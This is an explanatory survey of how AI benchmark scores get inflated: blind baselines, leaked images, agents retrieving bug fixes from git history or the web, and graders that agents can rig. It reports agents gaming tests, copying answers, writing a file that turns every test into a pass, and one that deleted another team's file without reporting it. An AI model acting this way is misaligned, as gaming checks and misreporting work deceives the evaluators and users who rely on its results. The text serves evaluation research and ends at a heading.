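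*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a blind test that builders can run before release. They train a model on some of the test questions, without the images or video, then score it on the others. They repeat this with different splits until the model has answered every question. On VSI-Bench, a video test of spatial reasoning that uses question templates, training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. Training helped little on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions blind. MMMU's questions vary too much for templates to help, so models more likely answer them blind by using general knowledge or memorized answers.

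For existing tests, Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro this removed 75% of the questions. Many of those may have been good questions, because if three models guess independently among four options, there is a 58% chance that at least one is right. B-Clean also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a five-option test with microscope images, cleaning cut GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even in that comparison, GPT-5.1 fell only one point behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro, a gap too small to mean much with 428 questions left.

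Developers can also train models to notice missing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, where the correct response is to decline. The share of such images that the models treated as real evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused some questions when the image was fine. This training is safer for users, but it will make blind baselines harder to interpret, because a model that declines gets a low blind score even on questions it could have answered from the text.

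### One frame, subtitles or a short clip

A tester can remove a video's pictures, most of its frames, the order of the frames or the speech. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these from 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each, and compared the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash's score when given 32 frames in the right order. A benchmark "breaks" at the first stage where some model with less information scores no more than 5 points below that score.

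| What the models were given | Benchmarks that broke |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the same test, with answers | 5 |
| One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None of these was enough | 38 |

So 35 of the 115 benchmarks failed before models were given any images. A single frame was rarely enough. It came within 5 points of the full score on 8 of the 78 benchmarks where the researchers tried every method at that stage. Captions did so on 23, but that result is less damning because captions convey much of what the video shows. Frame order mattered surprisingly little. On 51 benchmarks, models given shuffled frames kept a median of 96% of their normal score.

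Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% broke before any visual input, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song, Xu and colleagues note that many builders now use language models to write or refine questions, which can leave clues in the text. Another explanation is that the newer tests are too hard for Gemini, and a low score is easy to match. That may explain many of the cases where the options alone were enough, because Gemini often scored close to chance on those. But it scored far above chance in most of the cases where the question text was enough, so difficulty doesn't explain those.

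A model can score almost as well on a video test from a transcript of the speech as from the picture. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) reports that on the Video-MME questions that come with subtitles, a small Qwen model scored 61.6% from the transcript alone and 63.1% from 256 frames without subtitles. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) therefore gives separate scores with and without subtitles or sound. A score published without that detail could largely reflect how well the model reads subtitles.

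Audio tests have similar problems. One question in MMAU, a test of speech, music and other sounds, asks for the source of "the moo sound", which a model can answer without listening. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight models on three audio benchmarks and found that they kept 60–72% of their scores without the recordings. On MMAU, the models averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without it. The text-only language models they were built on scored 37.4%, and random guessing would score 25%. On the sound questions in MMAU-Pro, another of the three benchmarks, the recordings raised scores by only 2.9 points.

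Foo and colleagues also cut the recordings into two to five pieces. They report that among questions where a model needed audio, only 3–4% required the whole clip, because a model could answer the rest from at least one piece. This standard is lenient, since a model that guesses among four options on each of five pieces will be right at least once 76% of the time. The average score on half a clip is better evidence. On MMAU, moving from the full recording to half a clip lowered the score from 65.9% to 64.6% for music and from 67.2% to 57.5% for speech.

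### Whether the image, the text or both leaked

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of training contamination. In *unimodal* contamination, the training data included the question text, with or without its answer. In *cross-modal* contamination, it included the image together with the question. If the text and answer of the MMMU music question leaked, a model might choose "minor 6th" without seeing the notes, and a blind baseline could reveal it. But many exercises ask for the interval between two notes, so a model that trained on the full question may need the picture to recall which one this is. It would then fail the blind test even though it had memorized the answer.

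Images also commonly leak without their questions, for example when a test reuses a photo from the web. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compares three benchmarks with three training sets and reports that as many as 84% of a benchmark's images had a close match in a training set. The highest figure for images together with their questions and answers was 33%. Song, Xu and colleagues found that a tenth of the questions they collected use a video that also appears in another benchmark, so training on one test can expose a model to videos from another.

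Having seen a test image in training probably matters much less than having seen its answer. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, estimates that overlap between training and test images rarely changed a benchmark's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The effect can be larger in specialised fields. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that WSI-LLaVA, a model for reading tissue slides, scored 3–8 points higher on cases from its training data than on others. Such comparisons assume that the two groups are equally hard, but they aren't always. In the CLIP study, accuracy on one video dataset appeared to be 20 points lower on the overlapping examples because they differed from the rest in other ways.

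### Searching for copied images

Developers find copied pictures by comparing compact descriptions of the images. The kind that needs the least computation is a *perceptual hash*, a short code based on an image's broad pattern of light and dark. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using such hashes to remove test images from training data. It reports that 3,056 samples in one public training set shared an image with MMStar, the benchmark built to minimise leakage.

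Hashes catch resized or compressed copies, but *MONET* (2026) reports that they become unreliable when someone has flipped, cropped or recoloured the image. A neural network trained to recognise copies does better. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that is similar for an image and its altered copies. A program then searches the training data for the images whose embeddings are closest to each test image's. Using such a network, *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) found that 401 of the 558 test images in one Vietnamese captioning benchmark had near-copies in the training set of another.

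It is hard to decide how similar two images must be to count as a match. Two chest X-rays of different patients look more alike than two holiday photos of the same beach. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) sets its threshold so that only 1% of ordinary images in the training collection would count as matches, but scans of different patients taken from the same angle still exceed it, so someone has to inspect the pairs. A true match also doesn't show whether the question about the image leaked. For this reason, *FineVision* (2025), an open training set, was released with its matching images still included after a check against 66 benchmarks.

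### Reordered options and masked captions

Outsiders who can't search the training data can change the test slightly and see whether the score drops. For multiple-choice questions, Song, Lai and colleagues' method, MM-Detect, shuffles the options so that the right answer moves. A model that has memorized the original order should do worse. For captions, it hides key words and asks the model to fill them in, first in the original caption and then in a version machine-translated into Chinese and back. The image stays the same, so a model that does much better on the original wording may have seen that caption before.

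To test MM-Detect, the researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on data that included 1,340 ScienceQA test questions. These copies scored 69–72% on the test, compared with 61.4% for a clean copy. Reordering the options lowered their scores by 2.1–3.4 points and had almost no effect on the clean copy. On contaminated captions, scores fell by 3.4–6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the clean copy. The method therefore detects heavy contamination but doesn't measure it well. Even with the options reordered, the models kept about 6 of the 9 points they had gained from seeing ScienceQA.

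The researchers then tested twelve public models. The clearest multiple-choice result was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost 5.3 points on ScienceQA's published training questions and 2.4 on its test questions, but nothing on MMStar. The change was close to zero for most of the other models. The researchers label drops as small as 0.2 points "minor" leakage, but with 1,000 to 2,000 questions, a change of one point in either direction could easily be chance.

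The caption results are harder to trust. The researchers included a recent set of captions for vintage artworks because it was less likely to have leaked. But the two largest drops in the caption experiment occurred on that set, 5.7 points for Phi-3-Vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Either the set had leaked or the method produces false positives, perhaps because translation makes some captions harder to complete.

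*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that existing methods gave no stable signal of contamination. It proposes using an image generator to redraw each test picture with the same composition but a different correct answer. If the new version is no harder, a model that can solve the original should also solve it, while a model that memorized the old answer will tend to repeat it. The generator may fail to draw legible text or precise geometry, so for now the method suits photographs better than circuit diagrams.

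### Agents that work from screenshots

A desktop agent can also succeed while making little use of what is on the screen. Epoch AI examined 361 OSWorld tasks, all but the eight that need Google Drive. It judged that an agent could complete about 15% of them just by typing commands in a terminal. One such task, installing an extension in a code editor, takes a single command. In another 30%, the agent could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and short programs. For example, an agent that knows which spreadsheet is open can fill its blank cells with a few lines of Python, rather than by hand as a person would.

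The grader checks only the final state, so all of this is allowed, and a user who wants the spreadsheet filled won't care how it was done. The method matters if people read the score as a measure of how well a model sees and uses a screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, lists models that work from the screen separately from agents with extra channels, such as running code directly. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% in the screen-only group, and the best result overall was 90.2%. The separation is only partial, because an agent with a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no code tool, install a Python package for editing spreadsheets.

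About 10% of the tasks use live websites, which makes results hard to repeat. In one task, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults "next weekend" on TripAdvisor. The prices change daily, and the grader looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Zhu and colleagues found 13 tasks already broken in this way.

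The benchmark's maintainers change it too. In July 2025 they revised most of the instructions and graders, and by the time of Epoch AI's review they had updated about another 10% of the instructions. Many of these changes fixed real faults, but scores from before and after come from different tests, so a rise may not mean that agents improved. Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader rejects any search that doesn't set both the pick-up and drop-off times to noon.

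## Can an agent find the answer while it is being tested?

Coding benchmarks are especially prone to run-time contamination because most use bugs that somebody has already fixed. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can often find the fixes.

### Where the answers are

The nearest copy of the answer is often in the repository the agent is working on. Git, the program most software projects use to track their code, saves each change as a *commit* in a hidden folder. To set up a task, the benchmark's builder copies the whole project and rolls the visible files back to just before the fix. Unless the builder also prunes the hidden folder, it still contains every commit up to the day of copying, including the fix. An agent working on the username bug could run `git log --all --grep="UsernameValidator"` to list the commits whose messages mention the validator, including those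 made after the bug report, and then `git show` to print the fix.

An agent can also get the answer through a package manager such as pip, which downloads and installs published software. Evaluators often leave package managers connected because a task may need extra software, but the agent can then download later versions of the project it is supposed to repair. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 read corrected code in newer versions of the libraries it was meant to fix. In one run, o3 wrote that it would download the fix from GitHub for "a lesson" and then did so.

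An agent with web access can find the original pull requests, and sometimes a ready-made patch. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded a pull request as a file listing every changed line. Hacking challenges often have public walkthroughs. On Cybench, a set of such challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin the string, and submitted what it found. Other sites host copies of the benchmarks themselves. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found agents reading earlier agents' solutions to the same questions, which were online because transcripts are published so that others can check them.

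Cutting off the internet doesn't help if the answer is already in the environment. CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench solution string in a configuration file, and agents found it.

### A 20-point jump over a weekend

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how a model at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend of reinforcement learning. It reached roughly 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped. The task environments still contained the projects' later commit history, and the model had learned to search it. In one run, the model searched all commits for the name of a function, found the fix and printed it in full.

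The team pruned the history, but in a later run the agent tried to download Django's repository from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because parts of the test setup needed it to install software, and the agents then tried web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site. Many of these attempts failed, but they show why closing one channel at a time is slow. Adams and colleagues found leftover history in several related benchmarks too.

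*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same fault that Poolside ran into. In the official SWE-bench environments, a model in training could earn rewards by looking at future commits. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed those commits, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing future commits from training tasks. A model that learns to search for existing fixes during training may also do so during a test.

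### What happens when the channels are closed

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried to measure how much of a score comes from retrieved answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes using an AI agent to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing agent saw each task and the full transcript but not whether the run had passed. It found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all transcripts, the model found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

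Cursor then built a stricter harness. It replaces the Git history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks the network, except for a proxy through which the agent can install packages. Jain calls this control "best-effort". The agent can still get the corrected code from a package registry unless the proxy limits which versions the agent can download.

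On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the strict harness. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain gives more scores for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model (effort setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
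| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer drops from third place to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to third. Some of the gaps are small, but the pattern suggests that run-time contamination does not raise all models' scores equally. Opus 4.8 also lost more points at higher effort settings, about 4–5 at the three lowest and 8–9 at the two highest, perhaps because a longer run leaves more time to search for the answer.

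The 63% corresponds to about 55 of the 87.1 points that Opus 4.8 scored on SWE-bench Pro. If the model had needed every fix it retrieved, closing the channels would have cut its score to about 32%. It still scored 73%, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without the retrieved fix. The 14-point drop is a better estimate than the 55 points of how much retrieval raised the score, although it may be somewhat too high because the strict harness also blocks documentation and other legitimate help.

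Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Composer, which competes with the other models in the table, and Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result unfavorable to Cursor. The exact numbers also depend on the setup. Cursor's copies of the SWE-bench environments predated the maintainers' fix, and agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

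Datacurve, which also had a commercial interest, audited SWE-bench Pro runs and found that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had read the answer in the repository's history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. This seems to conflict with Cursor's result for Opus 4.6, but they could both be right if Opus 4.6 mostly copied fixes it could have worked out anyway. The two companies also used different setups. A talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) put attempts to recover fixes from the history at 25% for Opus 4.6, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The GPT models still lost 3–4 points in Cursor's strict harness, so checking the history alone can't show that a model's score is clean.

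Retrieval was much rarer in CAISI's older runs. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that in at least 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, agents had solved the task by looking up newer code. Newer agents are probably better at finding fixes, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 suggests. But Cursor used a different benchmark and detection method, so the two rates don't measure how fast the behavior has spread.

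### Test questions in the search results

Agents that search the web to answer questions can come across the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on three question sets and checked whether the agents' sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The sources included a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions. The rate was about 1% on the factual questions of SimpleQA and 2–4% on the science questions of GPQA.

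In one transcript, an agent worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in a copy of the dataset, and submitted the copied one, which was correct. Leaked questions might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. CAISI's *Background* quotes that figure without saying that it applies only to the leaked questions, which makes the effect look far larger than it was. Even if the figure means 15 percentage points, the drop is about 13 HLE questions, or half a point on the total score.

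The true effect could be larger, because the check covered only Hugging Face addresses that contained the benchmark's name. Search as a whole made a much bigger difference. It roughly tripled the HLE score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. The rest must have come from other pages, but the experiment can't separate the effect of useful evidence on those pages from that of leaked answers.

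Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face. They distinguish three kinds of search results: those that only point to a site that hosts tests, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the question with its answer. On MedMCQA, an old and widely copied set of medical exam questions, the open agent Tongyi Deep Research found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. When it found a leaked answer, its accuracy was above 95%.

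Their headline estimate, that such contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, is weaker. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 HLE questions they used (24.8%) and its score on the 77 whose search results contained no suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found a page with the answer for only three of the 149, so copied answers could account for at most two points of that difference. The 77 questions may simply be harder than the rest. On two of the other benchmarks, the agent scored lower on questions with suspicious search results.

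Some agents find leaked answers far more often than others. On MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, Tongyi Deep Research reached a page containing both the question and its answer less than 3% of the time. Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 sampled questions. Two agents could therefore have very different access to the answers on the same test, under the same rules, only because one has a better search tool.

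The measures that protect training data don't help much here. HLE and GPQA both carry canary strings, and users have to request access to the official copies. But Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded public copies, sometimes after removing the canary string.

### When is looking something up a skill?

Programmers routinely look things up, and a good agent should too. If someone using an old version of Django complains that their site accepts usernames ending in a line break, the best response may be to look up and copy the fix from a later version. An agent that spent an hour working out the fix from scratch would do a worse job. Pang and colleagues accept that reading benchmark material may be fine in everyday use, but they block it during tests.

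SWE-bench puts the agent in the position of a Django programmer before anybody had fixed the bug. As CAISI points out, an agent doing that job in real life couldn't look up a fix that nobody had written yet, so a copied fix doesn't show how well it would do the job.

A workable rule is to allow any information that would be available to someone doing the job the test is meant to represent. That includes documentation, other projects' code and older versions of the same project, but not the commit that fixed the bug. This rule doesn't always agree with evaluators' own lists of hacks. One of Poolside's examples is an agent that tried and failed to download what it called a "much older version" of Astropy, to see how a function had looked before recent changes. If the agent's description was right, this was ordinary investigation.

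Other cases are harder to judge. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent found a small public program similar to the one it had to build and used it for ideas. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognizing that a new problem resembles a solved one is a large part of programming. In another task, an agent has to extract the moves of a text adventure game from a video. GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for a written list instead. Someone who only wanted the moves wouldn't care where they came from, but the result wouldn't show whether the model can get information from a video.

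If an agent searches for answers when the evaluator didn't intend it to, its score is unreliable even if nobody told it not to search. CAISI defines cheating by the evaluator's intention, regardless of how the model interpreted the rules. The missing instruction still matters for judging the model's behavior. Vague rules can also cause a model that correctly infers and follows the evaluator's intention to score lower than one that doesn't.

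### Closed environments and open ones

The simplest protection is to remove the later history and network access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that has no network access, comes with the software each task needs already installed, and omits all history after the original issue. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adopts the same no-internet policy for coding tests.

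Partial blocks are easier to set up but leave gaps. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes moving the Git history to a hidden folder and blocking five GitHub addresses. The history is still inside the environment, so an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. The blocked addresses also don't include the one from which the agent in *The Verification Horizon* downloaded its patch. CAIS warns that stronger models may get around these measures.

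Blocking the internet entirely would also stop agents from using it for legitimate purposes. In CAISI's transcripts, the most common legitimate use was installing software. On hacking challenges, agents also read documentation and used FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with some code-breaking problems. CAISI therefore allows package installation and a list of approved sites on those tests. A full block would prevent search agents from using the skill being tested, so Pang and colleagues filter out known dataset sites and any address or query containing a benchmark's name. That filter would miss many leaks, such as when Tongyi Deep Research found its answer on the homework site Chegg.

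Terminal-Bench 3.0, by contrast, gives agents open internet access but instructs them not to look for solutions or hints specific to the task. Its developers argue that agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools. They call the instruction "surprisingly effective" but give no figures. When Poolside tried a similar instruction, its model looked up answers less often but did not stop, though the team was testing a version especially prone to doing so. The instruction also makes the rule explicit, so an evaluator can fairly fail any run that breaks it.

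A rule against looking up solutions still has to be enforced. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, written for version 2.0, gives a score of zero to any run that finds its solution online and has an AI judge check every passing run. If the judge misses a violation, the model that broke the rule gets a higher score than one that followed it. Solutions also keep appearing online after a benchmark is published. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks for version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

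Scores from closed and open environments measure different things. Either can be useful if readers know which one they are looking at, but often they don't. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, so CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the others' transcripts.

A third option is to let agents search only pages from before the benchmark's release, which comes close to what a person doing the original job could have read. Han and colleagues tried this with Perplexity's date filter. On HLE and SimpleQA, scores were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search. The filter depends on the dates websites give their pages, and it can let undated pages through. For bugs, the cutoff would also have to be the date of the original issue, because SWE-bench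 came out in 2023, four years after Django's programmers had fixed the username bug.

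## Can a score be earned without doing the task?

An agent that games the grader can earn a score without submitting a working fix, unlike one that copies the fix from the project's history. For example, SWE-bench could count a Django bug as fixed even if Django's validators still accepted usernames that end in a line break.

### The trust boundary

If a grader relies on anything the agent can alter, the agent can make it report success. Security engineers call the line between what a system controls and what an outsider can change a *trust boundary*. SWE-bench's trust boundary is in the wrong place, because its grader relies on something the agent can alter.

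SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch in a container (a sealed-off environment for running software), runs the tests and reads the results. Before running the tests, it restores the original test files, so rewriting a test has no effect. All five models in one CAISI analysis tried rewriting tests on SWE-bench Verified, and it never worked. But a patch can also add new files, which the grader leaves in place, and the program that runs the tests loads certain settings files automatically. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such file, nine lines long, can change every reported result to a pass, which lets almost any patch through.

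### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of grader gaming and sorted the causes into eight classes. The table lists the natural fix for each.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | Grade in a fresh environment and bring over only the submitted work |
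| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, in a file or at a public address | Add the solution only after the agent has stopped |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text that the agent wrote as if it were part of the grader | Treat the agent's output as data, and run submitted programs in a separate sandbox |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains instructions that sway a judging model | Mark the answer off from the judge's instructions, and try the judge on hostile answers |
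| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected keywords | Require a complete answer in a fixed format |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Check the required result, and try the grader on an agent that does nothing |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts a result, such as a test report, that the agent could have altered | Produce the result where the agent can't change it |
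| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need, such as administrator rights | Grant only what the task requires |

Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Open internet access, for example, matters only if something useful is online. Flaws can also combine, as when an agent with administrator rights shares an environment with its grader. Wang and colleagues turned the list into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. The last group of questions covers whether the builders attacked their own benchmark before release.

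Going through the checklist by hand takes time, so the researchers also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. It first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles anything an agent controls, then searches for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an attack that aims for the highest possible score without attempting the tasks. The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way and can take only actions available to a model during a test. Running the attack shows whether it works, which is easier than judging whether a suspected flaw is real.

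Without solving a single task, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. On the tenth, AgentBench, it still passed most of the tasks. AgentBench is a mixed collection, and the attack that worked on one part did not carry over to the rest.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but that number means less than the scores. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw of the second kind does more damage than dozens of the first. Isolation failures were fairly rare, for instance, but they were among the two classes that most often made a whole benchmark exploitable. (The other was trusting untrusted output.)

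BenchJack could study the grading code before planning an attack, and its only goal was to cheat, so these findings don't mean that today's leaderboard scores are fake.

### Repairing the graders

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new exploits in the patched versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

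They argue that patches hold if a benchmark keeps the agent and the grader well apart. If the two run in the same place, the agent can reach the patch too, and only a redesign will help. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four of the benchmarks that were more promising (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

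The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The researchers chose those four because the first patches had held, so it is not very surprising that later patches held too. SWE-bench Pro is also an awkward example of good separation, since isolation failure is one of the two main flaws listed for it. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack, and a stronger attacker might find one.

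A repaired grader must still accept honest solutions. Rajan's extra tests often rejected even the reference solution. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) builds a check that honest solutions still pass into the repair process.

To measure the problem, the researchers first told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five collections of command-line work, without showing them the grading code. The models successfully cheated on 323 tasks, or 16%. A judging model separated the cheats from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Some agents instead replaced the program that lists the resolutions with one that prints the expected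 lines. Others used different shortcuts on the same task, so blocking one would have left the rest available.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues' models could exploit 13 of the 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack's attack on Terminal-Bench passed nearly all of them. BenchJack did better mostly because it looked through the code for a flaw that all the tasks share, while the models saw one task description at a time. An agent in an ordinary test is closer to the second case, but a public benchmark's code is online, where an agent might look it up or a model might train on it.

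The repair process uses three agents. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a *fixer* edits the grader to block that attack. A *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the edit stays only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or ten rounds have gone by. Zhong and colleagues ran the hacker and the fixer on Gemini 3 Flash, then had stronger models attack the repaired graders:

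| Attack | Success on KernelBench | Success on Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% before, 0% after | 50% before, 39% after |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% before, 0% after | 39% before, 17% after |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% before, 0% after | not tested |

A weaker model could defend against stronger ones partly because its hacker was allowed to read the grading code. KernelBench rates an agent's program by its speedup, the reference program's running time divided by its own. One hacker that had read the code slowed down the reference program instead of tampering with the clock, the more obvious cheat, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the code, no agent did this.

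KernelBench was also the easier case because its tasks all share one grader, so a repair made for one protects the others. Terminal-Bench's tasks each have their own tests. To save money on KernelBench, the researchers didn't run the solver and only checked that the reference solution still passed. Honest attempts still passed at about the same rate, but the fixer had also blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code. The check missed this because the reference solution never loaded code that way.

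### How often do agents cheat without being told to?

All of those attackers had been told to cheat. To find out what agents do in ordinary tests, CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations for grader gaming and run-time contamination. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.1–4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating.

The 4.8% comes from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must attack a server through a particular vulnerability. The grader checks only for the effect, such as an unresponsive server, and some models overloaded the server instead. Several models found shortcuts on the same few of the 15 tasks, so the figure probably reflects those tasks more than the models. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate of successful grader gaming across five models was 0.2%, but all five cases came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated on 1% of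 its tasks.

Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed right.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues searched Cybench transcripts with a tool called Meerkat. They found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), spread over 13 tasks and four models. CAISI had found four cases. On BountyBench, another security test, Meerkat found an agent that couldn't run the vulnerable program because software was missing. The agent wrote a small demonstration that attacked itself, and the grader accepted it.

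The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking challenges with set rules, which every model in the analysis broke at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, although five models from two companies are too few to settle that. Frequent attempts don't necessarily inflate scores. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to their knowledge no published result has included a successful cheat.

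*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating directly, using hard assignments that each contain a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, a contest of visual skill, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Averaged over ten categories of task, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next step. Phan and colleagues also note that gaming contributed to a 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation breached another company.

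Whether all of this counts as cheating is debatable. Most CheatBench prompts describe a job interview or a competition without forbidding the shortcut, so the agent has to infer that it should do its own work. Phan and colleagues defend this by arguing that an interviewer doesn't list every prohibited act either. But the photograph prompt also includes an instruction to aim for the highest score possible, and an agent might reasonably assume it is allowed to use a file in its environment.

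In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad enough to include bad behaviour that isn't grader gaming in the usual sense. For example, one agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the borderline cases.

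### Why the rates can't be compared

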